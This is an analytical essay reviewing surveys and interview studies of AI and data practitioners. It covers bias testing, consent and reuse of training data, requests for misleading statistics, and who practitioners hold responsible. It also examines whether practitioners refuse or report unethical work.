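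These accounts are consistent across several kinds of work, so the whole trend is unlikely to be an illusion. They also fit Anaconda's finding about large organisations, since the review reports that startups find it harder to win support for responsible AI work. But the trend is towards formal rules, which may change little in practice. In a few studies of finance, hiring and healthcare, companies officially required fairness testing but rarely gave anyone the support or expertise to do it. More than 120 of the 161 studies, old and new, report that companies prioritise other AI development over responsible AI work.

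### How strong is the evidence of change?

In their review, Deng and colleagues cite eight earlier studies in which many participants had done no bias checks, and seven later ones in which many had established procedures for them. Seven is a small part of the 107 papers in the review published in 2023 or later, but many of those dealt with other subjects, such as privacy or explainability. The seven studies can show that routine checks exist, but we can't work out from a count of papers what share of companies run them.

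A second difficulty is that researchers may now be interviewing different kinds of people. Smith and colleagues (2025), one of the studies the review relies on for evidence about routine testing, interviewed practitioners who specialise in fairness, a job that once hardly existed. Suppose one researcher interviewed a bank's loan modeller in 2019 and another interviewed the bank's new head of fairness in 2025. The head of fairness would describe a far more formal process, even if the loan modeller still checked nothing. The new job is a real change, but we can't infer from it how many models are tested.

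The studies are also geographically narrow. About 80% of the papers included participants from the United States, and only nine included participants from Asia. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that the limits of the studies they reviewed also limit their conclusions. All nine team members have published papers that meet the review's criteria, and three helped write the 2018 survey.

Large surveys add some support, mostly about company policy. The review cites Akbar and colleagues (2024) and Bughin (2024), who both found that practitioners broadly agreed their companies had policies on responsible AI. Both took this as progress because people in earlier studies had not known of such ideas. Bughin, who surveyed more than 1,000 senior executives in the United States and Europe, also found that organisations struggled to put published guidelines into practice because the guidelines did not match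 the stages of building a system.

### What happens when researchers go back to the same people?

According to Deng and colleagues, Vaast (2025) interviewed the same 26 AI practitioners in 2020 and 2023, which avoided the problem of comparing different groups. The practitioners, whether or not they had much experience of responsible AI work, felt that people in general had come to treat AI ethics as more important.

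The same 26 people took part both times, so a change in who answered can't explain the result. This makes the study stronger than most of the before-and-after comparisons in the review, despite its size. But the result could have other explanations: many of them had probably moved into more senior jobs over the three years, where they would hear more about company policy, and the arrival of ChatGPT in late 2022 had brought AI ethics into the news. They could also have come to feel that the subject matters more without checking their models for bias more often.

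Vaast did find some signs of a change in practice. Deng and colleagues cite the study as evidence that companies had begun to create dedicated responsible AI roles. They also cite it as evidence that practitioners feared their work was becoming a box-ticking exercise.

### The re-run with 21 respondents

Oldfield (2023), in *Technical challenges and perception*, made the most direct comparison with the 2018 survey. She put the questions from Holstein and colleagues to a new group of practitioners to see what had improved. The result is among the weakest evidence in the debate, because only 21 people answered and she compared the raw percentages without running statistical tests. She had advertised the survey to more than 2,000 people and approached more than 100 directly.

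Among Oldfield's respondents, 45% said their team prioritised fairness, 40% said it did so moderately or a little, and 10% said not at all. Half had started within the previous six months or were just beginning. The 45% is about nine people, so even if Oldfield had chosen her respondents at random, the true share among similar practitioners could be anywhere from about a quarter to two thirds.

Compared with the 2018 respondents, more of her respondents had control over their data, but fewer considered fairness when collecting it. More had found fairness problems in their products, which could mean that the products were worse or that teams were looking harder. The share with metrics for monitoring fairness, the closest measure of routine bias checks in the comparison, was about 30% in both surveys.

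In the earlier survey, 71% said it would be very useful to have tools that reveal the side effects of a fix, such as a change that helps one group of customers and harms another. In Oldfield's survey, 11.2% did. She wondered whether such tools now existed, so that people no longer needed them. The drop is too large to be chance, even with only 21 people in her survey, but it could easily come from differences between the groups or in how the two surveys counted the answers. Half of her respondents worked at companies with fewer than 250 employees, while the earlier survey had reached many people at very large ones. Small companies tend to do less of this work, so her sample could also have missed real progress at large ones.

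Deng and colleagues use this study, which they cite as a 2024 survey, as their first piece of survey evidence for growing awareness. They quote Oldfield's remark about "a general move within the practitioner community to prioritize fairness", while noting the differences in sampling and design. Oldfield was more cautious. She wrote that her results "could indicate" such a move, but that her respondents' main reasons for prioritising fairness were to avoid lawsuits and bad publicity. She concluded overall that "very little has changed" since the earlier survey.

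The date is also wrong. The journal printed the paper in a 2024 volume, but Oldfield submitted it in September 2022, so her respondents answered before the shift that the review places at about 2023. Her survey can show at most what the situation was before that shift. The review sorts studies by year of publication, and others may have had similar delays, so some of the changes it dates to 2023 may have begun a year or two earlier.

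Some practitioners refused to take Oldfield's first survey because they feared their answers would make their company look bad. They were willing to answer similar questions in a second survey, which she had presented as a study of how people perceive AI. Of its 101 respondents, 19% worked on AI products. In that group, 84% said they considered fairness when developing products, 47% had found fairness problems, and 36% had an audit process for their model or product. The percentages are rough because the group was only about 19 people, but the same people answered all three questions, and more than twice as many considered fairness as had an audit process.

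### How far does the trend reach?

The review relies mainly on interviews, so its case still stands without Oldfield's survey. The evidence is good enough to say that some companies now have routine bias checks, written records and specialist staff, which were hard to find in studies from 2019 and 2020. We can't tell from it how common these are now, and Anaconda's three surveys can't show this either, because the last one ran in the spring of 2022.

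Repeating the 2022 question would help show whether bias checking has changed, if Anaconda put it to a similar mix of people and reported separately on those who put models into production. Asking respondents about the last model their team released would be a stronger test, because people find it harder to give a flattering answer about one recent model than about their organisation in general. The questions could cover whether anyone compared the model's errors across groups, which metric they used, and whether the result changed anything.

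The trend may not apply to every kind of model. Deng and colleagues stopped collecting papers in August 2025, and most of the studies they found concern predictive systems like the bank's loan model, which gives each applicant a score that a team can compare across groups. Practitioners working with generative systems, which produce text or images, told researchers that they struggled even to define a fair output. Deng and colleagues say it is unclear whether their findings on documentation, expertise and accountability apply to these systems.

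## What do they think about consent and data misuse, and what do they do?

Data can be misused by using it without consent, reusing it for a new purpose or analyzing it misleadingly, and the evidence differs for each. Most AI researchers want limits on training without permission, yet large AI companies train on vast amounts of public internet content. Practitioners who do privacy work worry mainly about leaks and seldom mention reuse. Many statisticians have heard clients ask for misleading analyses, but hardly anyone has asked machine learning researchers how often they produce misleading results.

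### Permission to train on public text and images

In their 2024 survey, O'Donovan and colleagues asked AI researchers what AI companies should have to do before training models on publicly available text and images. Only one in four would let companies train on anything public. The most common answer, chosen by 47% of university researchers and 43% of industry researchers, was that companies need explicit permission from the original creator. About one in five respondents overall preferred an opt-out, which lets companies use a work unless its creator objects. These choices resemble the options in the UK government's consultation on copyright and AI, which were to leave the law alone, require a licence in every case, create a broad exception for data mining, or create an exception with an opt-out.

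The UCL team asked this question because of disputes over copyright, so it is about the rights of creators. A wedding photographer, for example, could give a company permission to train on the pictures without asking any of the guests. The 47% is therefore weak evidence of what researchers think about getting consent from the people described in the data.

Researchers and the British public chose explicit permission at similar rates once "don't know" answers are excluded. The figures are 49% for the public, 49% for university researchers and 45% for industry researchers. Researchers look stricter in the raw results, where 37% of the public chose explicit permission, because 25% of the public answered "don't know", compared with 5% of the researchers. Tech Brew (2025) reported that people in the AI industry were more willing than the public to allow training on anything publicly available,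 by 25% to 20%, but without the "don't know" answers the figures are 26% and 27%.

This calculation assumes that undecided people would split the same way as everyone else, which may be wrong. Still, researchers most likely hold views similar to the public's and are more certain of them.

AI companies' practice is much closer to "anything public", or at best an opt-out, than to explicit permission. Press Gazette, a trade publication for journalists, quotes OpenAI as saying it develops its models with "information that is publicly available on the internet" and data it gets through partners. Onward, a British think tank that wants the law to permit this practice, writes that AI training relies on large volumes of publicly available data, and that major developers train their models abroad because British law has no clear exemption for commercial training.

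The gap is therefore between what researchers in the field think and what a few companies do. Most of the UCL respondents did not work for companies. Someone who studies medical scans and wants companies to get explicit permission has no say over what OpenAI collects. Even an engineer at OpenAI may have joined after others had assembled the data.

Face recognition is a better field for checking whether people act against their own beliefs, because its researchers built many of the datasets themselves. In a 2020 *Nature* survey reported by the trade site Biometric Update, 193 of 480 researchers said that people should give specific informed consent before researchers use images of their faces. Others thought it was enough to follow the images' licence. Biometric Update also reported that Raji and Fried audited more than 130 face datasets from the 43 years up to 2019, with about 145 million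 images of 17 million people. They found that researchers had largely given up on consent as their need for data grew.

Both findings are old, and the 193 people who wanted consent, only 40% of the sample, may not be the ones who built datasets without it. Some of the researchers who skipped consent probably considered this acceptable, so they disagreed with the 193 about ethics rather than violating their own standards.

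### Reusing personal data for a new purpose

Lee, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *I Don't Know If We're Doing Good*, interviewed 35 people at 25 companies who had done privacy work on AI products for consumers. Each interview began with one particular product, and the researchers asked what privacy meant for that product without offering a list of possible answers. They then sorted the answers into types of privacy intrusion:

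| Intrusion | People who raised it (of 35) |
|---|---|
| Insecurity: leaks and unauthorised access | 14 |
| Identification: linking data to a particular person | 10 |
| Exclusion: keeping people from knowing about or controlling the use of their data | 4 |
| Surveillance: monitoring what people do | 3 |
| Secondary use: using data for a new purpose without consent | 2 |

Only two of the 35 people brought up reuse. One, a software engineer, said that customers' information should serve no purpose "other than actually recommending them clothes". More would surely have objected to reuse if the researchers had mentioned it, just as more UCL respondents ticked data harms on a list than wrote about them. But Lee and colleagues recruited people with experience of privacy work, so the typical practitioner is probably less likely to think of reuse unprompted.

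AI also makes data reuse easy to miss. A team can take a model that colleagues trained on data from one product's customers and, with a little more training, adapt it for a second product. No customer records change hands, so the team may not notice that it is reusing data from customers who agreed only to the first use. One data scientist told Lee and colleagues that the team discussed privacy infrequently because so much of its work derived from an existing product. Lee and colleagues warn that a derivative product can still use data in ways that customers never accepted.

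Practitioners can also protect people's identities without addressing whether they consented. A designer working on a chatbot described removing names and phone numbers from clients' customer service records before using them as training data. This makes people harder to identify, but it doesn't establish whether customers who contacted customer service agreed to have their records used to train a chatbot.

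One software engineer said their team had dropped a product idea that required reusing personal data without consent, explaining that "our morals won't let us do this". This is one of the few accounts in this literature of somebody giving up a use of data on principle, and nobody knows how typical it is.

Nineteen of the 35 said that laws or company policy required them to do privacy work. One engineer said, "We don't do it by choice, like it's always enforced." Nine mentioned business interests, such as worried clients, and five wanted to build socially responsible AI.

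The same motive helps explain why practitioners rank privacy so highly. Deng and colleagues found four surveys that compared practitioners' priorities in responsible AI, and privacy came first in all of them. Fairness and transparency ranked high in two and lower in the other two. Deng and colleagues credit regulation for privacy's ranking, as they did for the early studies, and in interviews European practitioners often said they knew about privacy because of the General Data Protection Regulation. The rankings alone can't prove that regulation is the cause, but together with the interviews they make a good case.

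If practitioners value privacy mainly because of the law, they may stop once they have met the legal minimum. Six of the 35 described cases of this. In one, colleagues resisted a lead designer's call for more protection because the product was already compliant. But the law can't fully explain practitioners' concerns, because the European regulation also restricts the reuse of personal data, and only two people mentioned reuse.

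Training may be part of the problem. Eighteen people had taken company privacy training, often mandatory, and many found it too generic to help with their products. A software engineer said it provided "nothing but a general concept". Nineteen people described extra engineering work for privacy, such as more complicated ways of handling data, and seven said privacy requirements could make a model less accurate. Seven also said privacy work could hurt their careers, for instance because colleagues who skipped it finished more projects and were promoted sooner.

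Even people who want to protect data can struggle with the strongest tools. Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much a published result can reveal about any one person. A program M adds random noise to its results so that, for any two datasets d and d′ that differ in a single person's record, and for any set of possible results E:

Pr[M(d) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(d′) ∈ E] + δ

The person who publishes the data chooses ε and δ. With ε = 1 and δ = one in a million, changing one person's record can raise the probability of any result to at most about 2.7 times what it was, plus one in a million. A smaller ε gives more privacy and noisier results.

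Sarathy, Song and colleagues (*Don't Look at the Data!*, 2023) watched and interviewed 19 data practitioners who used a prototype tool to publish statistics about sensitive data. None was an expert in differential privacy, which the tool relied on, and it caused them difficulties at every stage of their work. They could not inspect the raw data first, as they normally would. They also had to set the range of a variable such as age from general knowledge, say 0 to 110, because the true minimum and maximum would reveal something about the people in the data. Some of the researchers had helped design the tool, which makes the long list of difficulties they reported more believable.

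Differential privacy helps protect people from being identified, but it doesn't stop their data from being reused. A bank could use it to publish statistics from customers' payment records for a purpose no customer had agreed to. Sarathy and colleagues report that the method may also discourage p-hacking (trying one analysis after another until something looks statistically significant), because each new query uses up part of a fixed privacy allowance.

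### Requests to make the results look better

P-hacking and similar tricks mislead people even when the data is accurate and everyone consented to its use. The best-known figures come from medicine. *Researcher Requests for Inappropriate Analysis and Reporting* (Wang, Yan and Katz, 2018) surveyed American biostatisticians, who analyse medical data for other researchers, using a random sample of American Statistical Association members. Respondents reported how often they had received each of 18 improper requests in the past five years and rated its seriousness from 0 to 5.

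The team analysed 390 responses. *Researcher Requests for Inappropriate Analysis and Reporting* reports a sample of 522 people, a response rate of 75%. But Shuster and Delcher (2019), who reanalysed the original data, write in *A Wake-Up Call to Statistical Consultants* that the team had asked 800 people, which makes the rate 49%. The 522 may include only those who described themselves as consulting biostatisticians. The lower rate is safer to use when judging whether people with bad experiences were more likely to respond.

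Berezow (2018), in *1 in 4 Statisticians Say They Were Asked to Commit Scientific Fraud*, listed several of the paper's results. These are the shares of respondents who had received each request at least once:

- 55% had a request to underreport results that were not statistically significant.
- 24% had a request to remove or alter records to better support the hypothesis.
- 7% had a request to change data to get the desired outcome.
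- 3% had a request to falsify the statistical significance of a result.

The most obvious kinds of fraud were requested least often. About 12 of the 390 people had been asked for a false significance level, while about 215 had been asked to play down a disappointing result. Another leading request, according to BloombergQuint's *No Wonder Scientists Ask Statisticians to Cook the Data*, concerned violations of a test's assumptions that would have turned a positive finding negative.

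In his headline, Berezow treats the 24% as requests for fraud. Shuster and Delcher are less sure, because the statistician has to guess why the researcher wants to remove a record. Suppose one researcher wants to correct an error by dropping a patient whose age appears as 212, and another wants to cheat by dropping the patients who got worse. Both might just ask for help removing outliers. Berezow accepts that some of the milder requests may come from ignorance of statistics.

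More importantly, the 24% of statisticians who were asked to alter records did not necessarily do so. As BloombergQuint points out, they did not have to say whether they complied, so anywhere from none to all of them may have. Wang and colleagues called for further study of how consultants handle such requests.

Shuster and Delcher used the data to estimate a national total for the last three requests in the list above, which were the most serious. They assumed that people who didn't answer had never received one. They counted a range such as "2–4" as two, and used the highest of each person's three answers instead of the sum. Even so, they were 95% confident that more than 1,800 of the association's 17,400 members had received at least one such request in five years, and that requests totaled more than 3,000. By comparison, the US Office of Research Integrity, which oversees investigations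 of misconduct in federally funded health research, received 215 new cases in 2017.

Shuster and Delcher call their estimate conservative, and it is conservative in how it treats people who did not respond. But if many respondents mistook honest data cleaning for cheating, the true total would be lower. Respondents may also misremember whether something happened four years ago or six, which makes the estimate less reliable.

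No comparable survey seems to exist for data scientists in companies. A manager at a bank could easily ask a data scientist to leave a bad quarter out of a model's test results. The data scientist might find it harder to object than an outside consultant would, because the manager decides on promotions.

### What machine learning researchers admit

Machine learning researchers can mislead readers without being asked to, even when every number they report is true. Suppose a researcher tests 20 versions of a loan model on the 1,000 applicants set aside for the final test and publishes only the best score. If every version is truly 80% accurate, chance moves each score by about √(0.8 × 0.2 / 1,000), or 1.3 percentage points. If the versions' errors are unrelated, the best of the 20 would score about 82% on average, and a two-point improvement is often enough to publish. In practice, the gain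 would be smaller because versions of one model share many of their mistakes.

*Position* (2026), a paper about how to verify published results, lists several bad practices in the field, including peeking at the test data, keeping only the best of several training attempts, and leaving difficult cases out of the test. Its authors had seen the last of these happen. General-purpose models add the problem of contamination. Companies train them on public text that may contain the test questions, so a model can score well by remembering the answers. According to *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), this problem is well known and strategies exist to avoid it, but reports of test results still often omit it.

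Nobody seems to have published the share of machine learning researchers who admit to any of this. In 2012, John and colleagues surveyed more than 2,000 psychologists. *Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis* (2021) reports that 67% admitted to selective reporting, and 54% to presenting a hypothesis they formed after seeing the results as if it had come first. It adds that someone could easily run such a study in machine learning.

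Figures from other fields should not be used to fill the gap. Times Higher Education's *Half of academics admit to 'questionable' research practices* covered a survey in which the practices researchers most often admitted to included not submitting negative studies for publication and playing down a study's limitations. The survey also counted taking insufficient notes and neglecting equipment as questionable. A machine learning researcher could have done none of these things and still have tuned a model on the test data.

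The closest studies in machine learning either don't measure how many people engage in misconduct or questionable practices, or don't collect admissions from those who do. For *Diagnostic Foundation for Evaluating LLMs' Research Integrity as Co-Scientists* (2026), 47 volunteers from AI, physics and medicine described up to three types of misconduct or questionable practice that they had seen or suspected were common. The researchers used the answers to help design a test for AI systems. The answers show which practices the volunteers thought of, but they can't show how many people engage in them, since several volunteers may have described the same habit in the same few colleagues.

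An older survey instead asked about ordinary working methods, without suggesting wrongdoing. Varoquaux reports that 36% of the authors invited from the NeurIPS 2019 conference and 49% of those from ICLR 2020 took part. Participants typically reported about four results for each model on each task, which is very few for telling a real improvement from luck. About half used a different random seed for each experiment. The seed fixes the random choices in training, so changing it can change a model's score. Varoquaux attributes these habits mostly to the cost of computing, so the weak evidence here is not a sign of dishonesty.

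Reading published papers can reveal misuse without relying on researchers to admit it. *We need to talk about random seeds* (2022) examined 85 papers on language processing and found that more than half used random seeds in a risky way, such as relying on a single seed.

In *GhostCite*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) combined a survey with an analysis of papers to study a lesser offence, citing references without checking them. Of the 94 researchers who gave valid responses, 41.5% admitted to copying reference entries into their papers unchecked. Among those who reviewed papers, 76.7% did not check the references thoroughly. The team also examined 56,381 papers from AI and computer security venues and found at least one invalid reference in 604 of them, or 1.07%. The share was 1.61% in 2025, up from an average of 0.89% over the previous five years.

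Around 40% of those surveyed admitted to the shortcut, while about 1% of the audited papers contained the kind of error it can cause, presumably because most copied references are correct. The survey and the audit covered different people, and the audit looked only for references that nobody could trace, so it would have missed a real paper that fails to support the claim. A high admission rate for peeking at test data would likewise not show how much harm peeking does, since some researchers who peek change nothing afterwards. Measuring that harm would require retesting their models on new data.

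### How could anyone measure repurposing inside companies?

There is no good estimate of how often companies use personal data for purposes people did not agree to. A larger survey of practitioners might not supply one, because many couldn't answer. A researcher who worked on machine learning tools told Lee and colleagues that "any one person probably doesn't know every single model that's happening". A product director said the real risk was hard to judge because data only sometimes left the company's own cloud account. Companies also have little reason to volunteer the information. Lee and colleagues point out that poor privacy practices can cause a scandal, while good ones rarely earn much praise.

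An investigator could start with the models instead of the people. At the bank, the investigator would pick a random sample of the models in use and trace each one back to every dataset behind it, including the data behind any earlier model that the team had adapted. They would then compare each use with what the bank told its customers when it collected the data, and calculate the share of models that go beyond what customers agreed to. Few companies would voluntarily let an outsider do this, so it would probably take a regulator or an auditor with a legal right to the records.

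A survey could still give a partial answer by asking practitioners who collected the last dataset they used, for what purpose, and whether anyone had checked that the new project fell within that purpose. Many would have to answer "don't know". That would itself be a finding, because someone who doesn't know why a company collected its data can't have checked whether people agreed to the new use.

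## Whom do they hold responsible, and would they refuse or report?

In Stack Overflow's 2018 survey, reported in Computer Weekly's *What would coders do in ethical grey areas?*, 58.5% of the programmers who answered said they would not write code for unethical purposes, 4.8% said they would, and 36.6% said it would depend on what the code was for. They were less decided about reporting such code. 46.5% said it would depend on the case, 35.7% said they would report it only inside the organisation, about 13% said they would do so publicly, and 4.6% said they would keep quiet.

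Most respondents (79%) felt obliged to consider the ethical implications of their code. But just under 20% held the developer most responsible when code serves an unethical purpose. A majority (57.5%) chose upper management, and 22% chose whoever had the idea.

These answers are consistent. A programmer at the bank could refuse to write code that hides fees from borrowers and still think the executive who ordered it deserves most of the blame. The 36.6% are harder to interpret, because someone who calls code unethical has presumably already considered its purpose. Perhaps they were thinking of degrees of wrongdoing. Stack Overflow's own summary, in *The 2018 Developer Survey Results are Live* (2018), was that respondents "see a lot of ethical gray".

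Press reports put the sample at 100,000 developers. Silge (2018), in *Public Data Release of Stack Overflow’s 2018 Developer Survey*, counts 98,855 usable responses, of which 67,441 were complete, so the ethics percentages may be based on fewer people. She also notes that underrepresented groups made up an even smaller share of respondents than of the workforce. The survey is now a historical baseline, and it covered programmers in general, not only data scientists.

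### Why the share who blame the builders runs from 7% to two thirds

Stack Overflow also asked who was primarily responsible for considering the ramifications of AI. Computer Weekly's *Coders feel responsible for impact of artificial intelligence on society* opens by saying that three-quarters of developers chose the people who create it. The article's own breakdown gives 47.8% for the creators, 27.9% for a government or other regulator, 16.6% for prominent industry leaders and 7.7% for nobody. Those four figures add up to 100%, so the correct share is just under half. (Creators and regulators together come to about three-quarters, which may be where the mistake began.)

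In one survey, about 20% held the developer most responsible for unethical code, while 48% gave the people who create AI the main responsibility for thinking about its effects. A developer can accept the task of thinking ahead without accepting the blame for whatever happens later. The answer options also differed. Respondents could not choose their own company's management in the question about AI, and "the people creating the AI" might include the managers who commission it.

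A year later, DataKind UK, whose volunteers do data science for charities, asked people in its network who was ultimately responsible for making sure AI doesn't harm society. The most common answer, from 26% of the 99 respondents, was that several bodies, such as regulators and companies, share the responsibility. Another 20% chose government, and only 7% chose data scientists and developers.

The AI researchers in UCL's 2024 survey seem to have taken the opposite view. Two thirds agreed that the creators of AI systems "should be held responsible" for the systems' effects. O'Donovan and colleagues were surprised by how many agreed, and interpreted the result as a desire to take responsibility.

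| Respondents | Question | Share choosing the people who build it |
|---|---|---|
| Programmers, 2018 | Who is most responsible for unethical code? | just under 20% |
| Programmers, 2018 | Who is primarily responsible for considering AI's ramifications? | 47.8% |
| DataKind UK's network, 2019 | Who is ultimately responsible for making sure AI doesn't harm society? | 7% |
| AI researchers, 2024 | Should the people who create AI systems be held responsible for their impacts? | about 67% |

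Much of the spread could come from the wording, as it did with worries about bias. A data scientist who blames the bank's directors, the regulator and the builders alike for a faulty loan model will agree that the builders should be held responsible. Asked who is *most* responsible, she may name the directors. If everyone answered this way, UCL would have reported 100% and DataKind UK 0%, even though the two groups agreed.

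The UCL wording also doesn't specify who "the people who create AI systems" are or what holding them responsible would involve. Most of the respondents were university researchers, who may have pictured a large company paying damages rather than having to answer for their own work. O'Donovan and colleagues see some evidence of a "division of moral labour", in which scientists are responsible for the research and society is responsible for how people use it.

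Many respondents also say they feel responsible when surveys ask about their own work. *An Empirical Study on Decision-Making Aspects in Responsible Software Engineering for AI* (2025) asked practitioners how responsible they felt for the ethical implications of what they develop, and a substantial share felt highly responsible. They did not have to compare their responsibility with a manager's or a regulator's, and they could say they felt responsible without having acted on it. About 30% of the same respondents never worked with experts in fields such as ethics or law on their AI projects, and only about 4% always did.

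One man interviewed in *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026) described AI systems as "bits on bits on bits on bits", with so many layers that responsibility spreads out among the people who built them. Another participant, Divya, said in 2021 that no specific group is necessarily responsible, but that only developers who know the data pipeline can remove bias. Manish, interviewed in 2023, argued that developers can't shift responsibility onto the data.

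Divya distinguishes being at fault from being able to act, while the survey questions conflate the two. The bank's data scientist did not cause decades of unequal pay. But she may be the only person who knows that the model relies on income, and that gives her a duty even if others are to blame.

### Does blaming others make people less willing to refuse?

DataKind UK also asked whether people would write code for something they believed could be harmful. Of its respondents, 42% said they would not, 3% said they would, and 56% said they might, depending on the product and the circumstances. DataKind UK suggests that if data scientists think others are ultimately responsible, it makes sense that they don't feel they should turn a project down.

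Stack Overflow's results count against this explanation. Its respondents also placed most of the responsibility on others, yet a majority said they would refuse. The lower figure in DataKind UK's survey probably has more to do with the words "could be harmful". Almost any useful system could harm someone, including a model that predicts which patients need an urgent scan, so a careful person might well answer that it depends. DataKind UK published the individual responses, so anyone could check whether the people who blamed others were also willing to write the code.

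A code of ethics might have settled the question for these people, but 84% of the 99 respondents had not signed one, and 38% said this was because they didn't know such codes existed. One respondent thought signing would only declare their ethical behavior to others, not change it.

### What AI researchers said they would do about weapons

For *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang and colleagues surveyed AI researchers in 2019. They showed each person two of three military uses of AI and asked whether they would support or oppose other researchers working on them. Fifty-eight percent strongly opposed work on lethal autonomous weapons, compared with 20% for surveillance tools for intelligence agencies and 6% for military logistics.

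Researchers who opposed a use then said what they would do if their organisation took it on. Of those who opposed work on autonomous weapons, 75% said they would avoid the project themselves, 42% would resign or threaten to, and fewer than 1% would do nothing. Of all researchers, including those who didn't object, 31% would resign or threaten to, and 25% would speak out to the media or online.

The 31% is weaker evidence than it seems that researchers' readiness to resign would be a powerful check on employers. It counts resigning and threatening to resign together, and a threat can be withdrawn. Respondents were also more likely to work in universities than the researchers who didn't reply, and many of them will never have to make this choice. They were most opposed to weapons, the most extreme of the three uses. Most data scientists face more ordinary dilemmas, and strong opposition was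 much less common in the survey's milder cases.

Employees' objections to government contracts had different outcomes at Google and Palantir. In 2018, about 3,000 Google employees signed a petition against Project Maven, the company's image-analysis work for the US Department of Defense. Google then decided not to renew the contract, which Zhang and colleagues describe as a result of the protest. Of the researchers they surveyed, 59% supported Google's decision and 9% opposed it. Palantir, a data analysis company, kept its contract to work for US immigration enforcement, although its chief executive said that some of his favourite employees had left because of that work (Widder, Zhen and colleagues, 2023, *It's about power*).

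### What people did when they saw a harmful decision

In *People, Power and Technology*, Miller and Coldicutt (2019) asked about past events instead of intentions. The polling company Ipsos MORI surveyed 1,010 British technology workers online for Miller and Coldicutt's think tank, Doteveryone, in February and March 2019. Of these, 28% had experienced a decision about a technology that they felt could have negative consequences for people or society. Their examples included a product sold without proper testing, addictive features, and too much monitoring of people.

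The 287 people in this group then said what they had done, and could give more than one answer:

- 51% raised it with colleagues.
- 47% raised it with a manager or the human resources department.
- 29% reported it to an external body.
- 18% left the company.
- 10% did nothing.

This is the best evidence here that technology workers act on their concerns, because they had already taken these actions, some of which required sacrifice. The evidence still depends on what people remember and admit. It also leaves out anyone who worked on something harmful without noticing, and anyone who had left technology altogether by 2019.

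People who worked in AI reported all of this at higher rates. About 59% had seen a potentially harmful decision, and 27% of those had left a company as a result, or about one in six of all the AI workers. But only 53 people in the whole survey had left a job for this reason, so the AI figure is based on fewer than 53 people.

Miller and Coldicutt also report that 79% of those who raised a concern, inside or outside the company, had it satisfactorily resolved. In AI the share was 93%, which is surprising given the 27% who left. If only 7% of the AI workers who spoke up were dissatisfied, most of those who left must have either told nobody or left despite a resolution they called satisfactory. "Resolved" may often have meant that the person no longer had to deal with the problem. One of the engineers surveyed by Widder and colleagues got a transfer and said, "I didn't kill the project, but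 I also didn't contribute to it."

Newer surveys are less encouraging. IT Brew's *what to do when faced with a moral dilemma as a developer* (2026) describes a 2024 survey of 421 developers, done for researchers at the University of Oslo and the Peace Research Institute Oslo. More than half had regretted the social impact of a project at their current company. According to IT Brew, most would also ignore the problem if work put them in a compromising position. Both answers reflect badly on the respondents, which is a reason to take them seriously.

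*Who Speaks for Ethics?* (Olson, Fischer and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 217 software practitioners, 14% of them data scientists, about ethical concerns at work. The participants were recruited through a website that pays people to take part in research. Of the 181 who answered the question, 38% said their employer had asked them to contribute to software they considered unethical.

A larger group of 123 people said that their employer's software raised ethical issues. About 61% of them felt that the company valued their opinions on these issues. A quarter said they could rarely or never intervene, and 19% rarely or never told senior colleagues what they thought. Of the 116 who answered a question about the effect of sharing their views with senior colleagues, 27% said it rarely or never influenced the final product.

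Women were more likely than men to feel that the company valued their opinions, and to share their views with senior colleagues. Black respondents were more likely than white respondents to feel valued, and to say that their views had influenced the product. These results are the reverse of what one might expect, but they are hard to interpret because, as Olson and colleagues acknowledge, sex, race and country overlap heavily in the sample. Its two largest groups were 62 white men from richer countries, mostly in Europe and North America, and 61 Black women from poorer ones, mostly in Africa. Perhaps companies did listen more to women and Black practitioners, or perhaps companies are different in the countries where many of them live.

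### What refusal looks like

Widder and colleagues give the most detailed accounts of what happens after someone objects. They asked software engineers whether they had ever had ethical concerns about a system they had to work on, without defining "ethical". Between May and August 2022, 115 people answered, and 21 of them gave interviews. The researchers advertised on Twitter, on programmers' forums and in groups interested in software ethics, which drew people who had concerns to report. As the researchers acknowledge, the answers therefore can't show how common any problem is. The most common concerns were about military work (17 people), privacy (14), advertising (13) and surveillance (11).

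Engineers could change less when their objections threatened more of the business. One interviewee noticed an error in software that simulated construction cranes. There had been several serious crane accidents, and the company investigated at once and found a data entry mistake. Another interviewee, who worked on fraud prevention at a payday lender, objected to the lending but not to his own task. He never saw a way to raise his objection, because "you're actually asking to shut down the business".

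Objections to a single feature fell in between, and engineers who raised them could at least propose an alternative. The engineer who spotted the crane error also described having to write code that rounded the coordinates of houses when checking whether they qualified for insurance. He realised that rounding could put some houses on the wrong side of a boundary and deny their owners cover. He suggested adding a third answer besides yes and no, so that someone would review houses near the boundary. The client said she didn't care. His manager reprimanded him for speaking out of turn and threatened to fire him, and he quit.

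His fix was cheap and technically sound, but it failed because other people decided whether to use it. An engineer working on face recognition did better by leaving ethics out of the argument. He worried that software able to pick a stranger out of a crowd could be used for surveillance. He told his managers that the team had too few staff to build it, and persuaded them to settle for software that checks whether two pictures show the same person.

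Some people refused without telling anyone. An engineer whose employer wanted to get past spam filters deliberately wrote code that worked badly. Another pretended to finish a task. Stack Overflow's question didn't cover what they did, since they neither openly refused to write the code nor wrote it as asked. An employer counting refusals would also miss them.

Open refusal sometimes worked. One interviewee refused to put patients at risk by rushing out an update to hospital software. He told a manager to discipline or fire him instead, and the managers reconsidered the update. In other cases the work went to someone else. One respondent who turned down a contract regretted it when the company hired a replacement, and thought it would have been more ethical to take the job and do it badly.

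Whether a departure stops a project seems to depend on how hard the person is to replace. A contractor at a marketing consultancy had to build a model to find customers who were likely to "take on unsustainable amounts of debt", so that a lender could sell them expensive loans. The contractor left, and later thought that this had probably ended the project because nobody else there had serious software development skills. One resignation would be unlikely to stop a project at a large bank with forty data scientists.

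### When the request comes from a client

Contractors and consultants have to please a client as well as a manager. Several told Widder and colleagues that they had to compromise to keep clients happy because future contracts depended on it. A client can also appeal to the practitioner's manager, as in the insurance case, where the manager sided with the client.

The biostatisticians who reported improper requests from researchers were in a similar position, and data scientists describe it too. For *Beyond technical fixes*, a doctoral dissertation at the University of Glasgow, Weaver (2026) interviewed working data scientists about the ethical problems they meet. These included unethical requests from clients, sensitive data, data labelling and the later use of models. Some interviewees felt unprepared for such problems.

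They also differed over who should be the "custodian of ethics". Some said the organisation, some said themselves, and others said both. If a client asks for something improper, a data scientist who regards the employer as the custodian can pass the request to a manager and consider the duty done, while one who regards herself as the custodian may have to refuse the client alone. Weaver argues that personal virtue and professional codes are not enough, because much of the harm comes from who holds power over data and what they want from it.

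### Would legal protection lead more people to report?

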